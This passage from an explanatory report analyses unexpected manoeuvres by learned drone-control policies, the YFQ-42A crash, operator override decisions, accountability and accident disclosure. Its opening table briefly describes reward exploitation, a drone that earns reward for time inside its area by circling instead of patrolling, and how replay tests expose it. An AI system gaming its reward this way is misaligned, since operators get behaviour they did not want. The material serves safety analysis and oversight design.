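| Reward exploitation | The policy earns reward in a way its designers did not want | A drone that earns reward for time inside its area circles in the middle and never patrols | Change the reward and retrain |
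| Out-of-distribution input | The situation is unlike those in training | A drone trained in rectangles meets a five-sided area | Narrow the operating domain now and widen the training later |
| Integration fault | Sound components exchange wrong or late data | The aircraft sends altitude in metres to a policy that expects feet | Correct the interface and keep the policy |
| Conventional fault | A physical part or a hand-written program fails | An autopilot miscalculates the aircraft's weight | Repair it as on any aircraft |

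Only the first four have much to do with learning, since integration and conventional faults can affect any aircraft that relies on software. Search similarly warns that a bug in a new software update can cause mistakes no matter how long or well an agent has trained.

Some causes of an unexpected manoeuvre look alike from the cockpit. To tell reward exploitation from an out-of-distribution input, engineers can put the policy back in situations like those it trained on. An exploiting policy still misbehaves there and earns a high reward for it, while a policy that had only met an unfamiliar input flies well again. A suspected integration fault should disappear when engineers replay the flight with corrected data.

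Operators cannot tell from a log whether an unexpected manoeuvre was sound or came from a wrong requirement, because that depends on what people wanted. In Search's patrol example, an agent that cuts a corner to cover more ground might be doing what the crew would have chosen or violating a requirement they forgot to state, so somebody has to ask them.

Developers may also put a manoeuvre in the first class too readily, because a tactical benefit is easy to invent after the event and a deadline makes that explanation appealing. The team should write down the supposed benefit, then remove it from the replay. For example, if the drone took a longer route to watch a target, it should take the shorter route when engineers delete the target. If it still takes the longer route, the explanation was wrong.

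A single event can have several causes. If the interface supplies altitude in metres instead of feet, the policy could receive a value that never appeared in its training, and its erratic response would look like a failure of the network. Engineers should list the interface error as the first cause, because correcting only the policy would leave that error in place to affect the next one.

### The YFQ-42A crash

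A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. The same day, General Atomics announced a pause in flying and said it was "premature to speculate" about the cause (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026).

OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, was quicker to attribute the crash to AI. It describes an investigation into "the AI system's malfunction". The stated reasoning is that the drone relies on AI for both mission autonomy and flying, so a crash must be a malfunction of the AI or of its integration. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

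The Air Force and General Atomics reviewed the accident together, and General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy, which Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply. The published evidence suggests a conventional fault, so blaming the "AI pilot" would have sent engineers to the wrong company.

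The fullest account of the autopilot comes from the company's president, David Alexander, in an interview with Aviation Week. Trimble reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for tight turns and high g, and that one had flown only about 43 times. Even 43 flights without a failure could not have ruled out a failure rate as high as about 7 percent per flight, so a fault at this stage should not be surprising.

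Alexander also said that the autopilot has to limit its commands and scale those limits with speed, which "gets really complicated". Trimble describes the autopilot as a non-linear inversion design. This type of autopilot starts from the desired motion and uses a stored model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it, so errors in the model cause errors in those movements.

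A rough calculation shows how much the centre of gravity can matter. Take an invented 5,000-kilogram jet whose autopilot places the centre of gravity 10 centimetres from its true position. In level flight, lift roughly equals weight, so the unplanned turning force on the nose is

5,000 × 9.8 × 0.1 = 4,900 newton-metres

If the jet's resistance to pitching (its moment of inertia) is 20,000 kg·m², the nose would accelerate up or down at about 14 degrees per second squared and move 7 degrees in the first second if nothing corrected it. The autopilot would normally sense and correct the error, but just after take-off it has less time and height to do so, and the control surfaces are less effective at low speed. General Atomics has not said how large the real error was or which way the nose went.

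Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change after what the company calls a stringent evaluation. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, and that the company announced this the next day.

The public account omits most of what another test team would want to know. It doesn't specify whether someone entered a wrong weight, a fuel sensor gave a wrong reading, or the formula was wrong, and the search for similar cases would differ for each cause. It also omits whether the mission autonomy was on, whether anyone tried to intervene, and how engineers tested the repair. Judging by how the aircraft normally flies, the mission autonomy could well have been idle during the crash. The YFQ-42A takes off automatically at the push of a button, and in the February test an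 operator had activated the autonomy from a ground console.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, told reporters that the response "validates our approach" of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. A fault that destroys an empty drone over the desert is indeed far better than one that appears beside a crewed fighter, but his statement plays down the setback the crash caused. Wolfe (2026), in *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*, observes that "fail fast" testing can stall when a programme has only a few expensive prototypes. Helfrich answers that the rival YFQ-44A flew an exercise the same week, so the programme as a whole kept moving. That is true, but the YFQ-42A's own flight testing still lost more than six weeks.

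Later events suggest that the repair has held. Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* reports that the aircraft won an initial production contract in June and has flown in formation with the F-35 and the F-15E. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by 1 December the aircraft had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target. Nobody has published the number of flights since May, so readers can't calculate how reliable the repair has been.

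### Stop when surprised, or judge the surprise?

Search admits that test pilots instinctively stop when a machine surprises them. That instinct is right for traditional aircraft, because software that follows written rules should do only what its programmers specified. He argues that operators of learned agents should instead "expect surprises and judge them on their merits", because the Air Force buys these agents to find solutions that people would not.

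Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's manoeuvres are faulty, and that 80 percent of the faulty ones and 10 percent of the sound ones surprise the operator. In 1,000 manoeuvres there are 20 faulty ones, of which 16 surprise the operator, and 980 sound ones, of which 98 do. The chance that a surprising manoeuvre is faulty is therefore

16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 0.14

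or about 14 percent. A surprise makes a fault seven times as likely as it was before, yet six surprises out of seven are harmless.

Whether to override then depends on costs. If an override always prevents the harm, it pays when

0.14 × cost of a fault > 0.86 × cost of a needless override

which means when a fault costs more than about six times as much as a needless override. In a trial, a needless override costs one test point and a fault might cost an aircraft, so the pilot should stop. In combat, the override might pull away a drone that is distracting an enemy from a crewed fighter, and the two costs could be much closer.

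The threshold moves a great deal with the agent and the crew.

| Invented case | Faulty manoeuvres | Sound ones that surprise | Chance that a surprise is faulty | Override pays if a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 10% | 14% | 6 needless overrides |
| First flights of a new agent | 20% | 10% | 67% | Half a needless override |
| Same agent as the first row, better-prepared operator | 2% | 2% | 45% | 1.2 needless overrides |
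| Mature agent | 0.1% | 10% | 0.8% | 125 needless overrides |

Search's override fits the second row. Stopping was plainly correct on the first live flight of new software, with a safe heading ready, and is compatible with his argument for more tolerance later. The third row quantifies what operators could gain by watching an agent in the simulator beforehand, as the HAVE REMY crews did.

Both rules miss the four manoeuvres in 1,000 that are faulty but surprise nobody. An aircraft can drift smoothly towards the wrong place and look normal to its operator. Only the safety layer, or a check that doesn't rely on surprise, can catch these manoeuvres.

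To judge a surprise on its merits, the operator needs some further test. It might be whether the aircraft's current path keeps it inside its limits, clear of other traffic and consistent with the order. Suppose this quick check flags 90 percent of the surprising faults and 15 percent of the surprising sound manoeuvres. Out of 1,000 manoeuvres, the results would be:

| Rule | Needless overrides | Surprising faults let through |
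|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever surprised | 98 | 0 |
| Check, then decide | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Never override | 0 | 16 |

Checking saves 83.3 needless overrides and lets through 1.6 more faults than always stopping, so it is the better rule if a fault does less than about 52 times as much harm as a needless override (83.3 / 1.6). If the ratio is below about one, overriding isn't worthwhile at all. On these numbers, Search is right about a wide range of ordinary mistakes, such as a wasted patrol leg or a missed chance to photograph something, but wrong about any surprise that might end in a collision, because losing a fighter and its pilot is more than 50 times as bad as losing any plausible patrol.

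### When there is no time to judge

The check also takes time. A drone at 400 knots covers about 675 feet per second and needs 8,200 feet to turn away from a boundary straight ahead. If it fails to turn when it is 15,000 feet from the boundary, it reaches the last safe point about 10 seconds later. The radio link takes one second and the operator's reaction takes 1.5, which leaves 7.5 seconds for judgement. If the drone is 10,000 feet from the boundary, the operator has only about a fifth of a second to judge, so they should stop the manoeuvre immediately and let the engineers decide later whether that was necessary.

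A display could show this remaining time as a countdown. Operators could then judge the manoeuvre until time runs short, and override it at that point. When there is too little time from the start for any human to react, as in a close pass between two jets, only an automatic system can help.

Supervising a drone also takes up the operator's time. Search describes a pilot who is busy intercepting an enemy fighter and can send a drone only one command every five minutes, which is too slow to supervise a 20-second turn. Search estimates that one person might manage hundreds of drones patrolling fixed areas, but only one when landing a jet by hand. The arithmetic above supports his view that the agent manual should take the operator's attention into account.

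Overriding the aircraft can also be more dangerous than letting it continue. On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper drone, WK050, touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport. Its computer didn't detect the landing, so near the end of the runway it aborted the landing and climbed away. The drone must have looked out of control to the crew. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* quotes the investigation's finding that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have made another approach.

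The climb was sound but looked like a fault. WK050's pilot and Search both responded to unexpected behaviour, but cutting the engine at 12 metres left the aircraft no way to recover, while a planned heading is safe even if the behaviour turns out to be harmless. Much of the disagreement over when to override would matter less if the default override always did little harm and could be reversed, and designers have more control over that default than over an operator's instincts.

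### Who answers for the manoeuvre

Search argues that the Air Force should spell out what operators are responsible for, since otherwise operators will have no reason to trust the drones or accept responsibility for them. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* goes further, arguing that commanders "must own every authority and risk" because an order makes a person answerable but not a software agent. The essay bases its argument about command on a hobby project in which software agents look for cheap computer hardware, so it provides no evidence about aircraft.

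The argument is right that responsibility can't rest with the software, but holding the commander responsible for everything is less convincing when the cause is an autopilot that misestimates the aircraft's weight. The commander decided to fly and accepted the known risks, but had no means of finding that error, whereas the manufacturer did. A software company should answer for the tests it skipped, the approving authority for the operating domain it allowed, and the operator for the decision to override or not.

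Dividing responsibility this way risks letting everyone blame someone else. Tracing the layer where the first error occurred before assigning blame makes that harder, because it narrows the dispute to the people who could have prevented that error. One named person should still be responsible for the decision to fly.

Investigators should judge the operator by what the display showed, the time available and the rule in force, not by the outcome. Under the "check, then decide" rule above, an operator who does everything right still lets through 1.6 surprising faults in 1,000 manoeuvres. If the service punishes operators for those faults, they will soon override every surprising manoeuvre, regardless of the manual. If it punishes needless overrides instead, they will hesitate to override when they should.

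### What investigators can publish

After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally runs a safety investigation in which witnesses can speak in confidence. The Air Force keeps their statements and the investigators' deliberations from the public because people are more candid about their mistakes when nobody can use their statements against them. A separate accident board writes a public report.

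Those reports can be very detailed. Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026) summarises one on an F-16 that crashed in December 2025. The report identifies the engine stages where vanes had turned out of position and blades had broken, and traces a contributing cause to damage in October 2021, when the engine was in another aircraft. It states that investigators couldn't determine why the vanes had turned.

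Uncrewed aircraft get such reports too. Portal Obronny's *USA zniszczyły drona MQ-9 Reaper*, a Polish article, describes a board's findings on an MQ-9 lost in the Middle East in August 2025. The board thought the most likely cause was a damaged wire in the fuel system. It noted that the drone had not made a check flight after an engine change, which Air Force rules require for most crewed aircraft but not for the MQ-9. The location was withheld from the report.

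No comparable report on the YFQ-42A had appeared by early December 2026. The F-16 report took more than nine months, so one on the YFQ-42A could still come in early 2027, if the Air Force intends to release one. The public explanation so far comes from one sentence by the manufacturer and an interview with its president, given while the company was competing for a production contract. The Air Force took part in the review and has not contradicted the account, which makes it credible, but outsiders can't check it.

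The Ministry of Defence published its *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019) to inform both the chain of command and the public, according to the report's page. It released the WK050 report only after a freedom of information request, and with parts blacked out. In its covering letter, the Ministry of Defence (2019) said the redactions were needed to protect personal data, relations with allies, and a contractor that could be harmed if technical details of its system came out.

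Much of an inquiry into a learned policy could be withheld to protect the contractor's interests, because the training scenarios, reward and replay results that explain the manoeuvre are also technical details of a commercial product. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knows that a drone turns the wrong way near a cut-off corner will try to lure it there. But an air force could publish the layer at fault, the class of cause, whether the replay reproduced the command, and how many similar cases engineers found, without revealing any weights or tactics.

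Outsiders currently learn little even from successful flights. After an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in October, the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the drone flew or give details of its autonomy software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. People outside the programme therefore cannot tell whether any of the drone's turns surprised the pilot.
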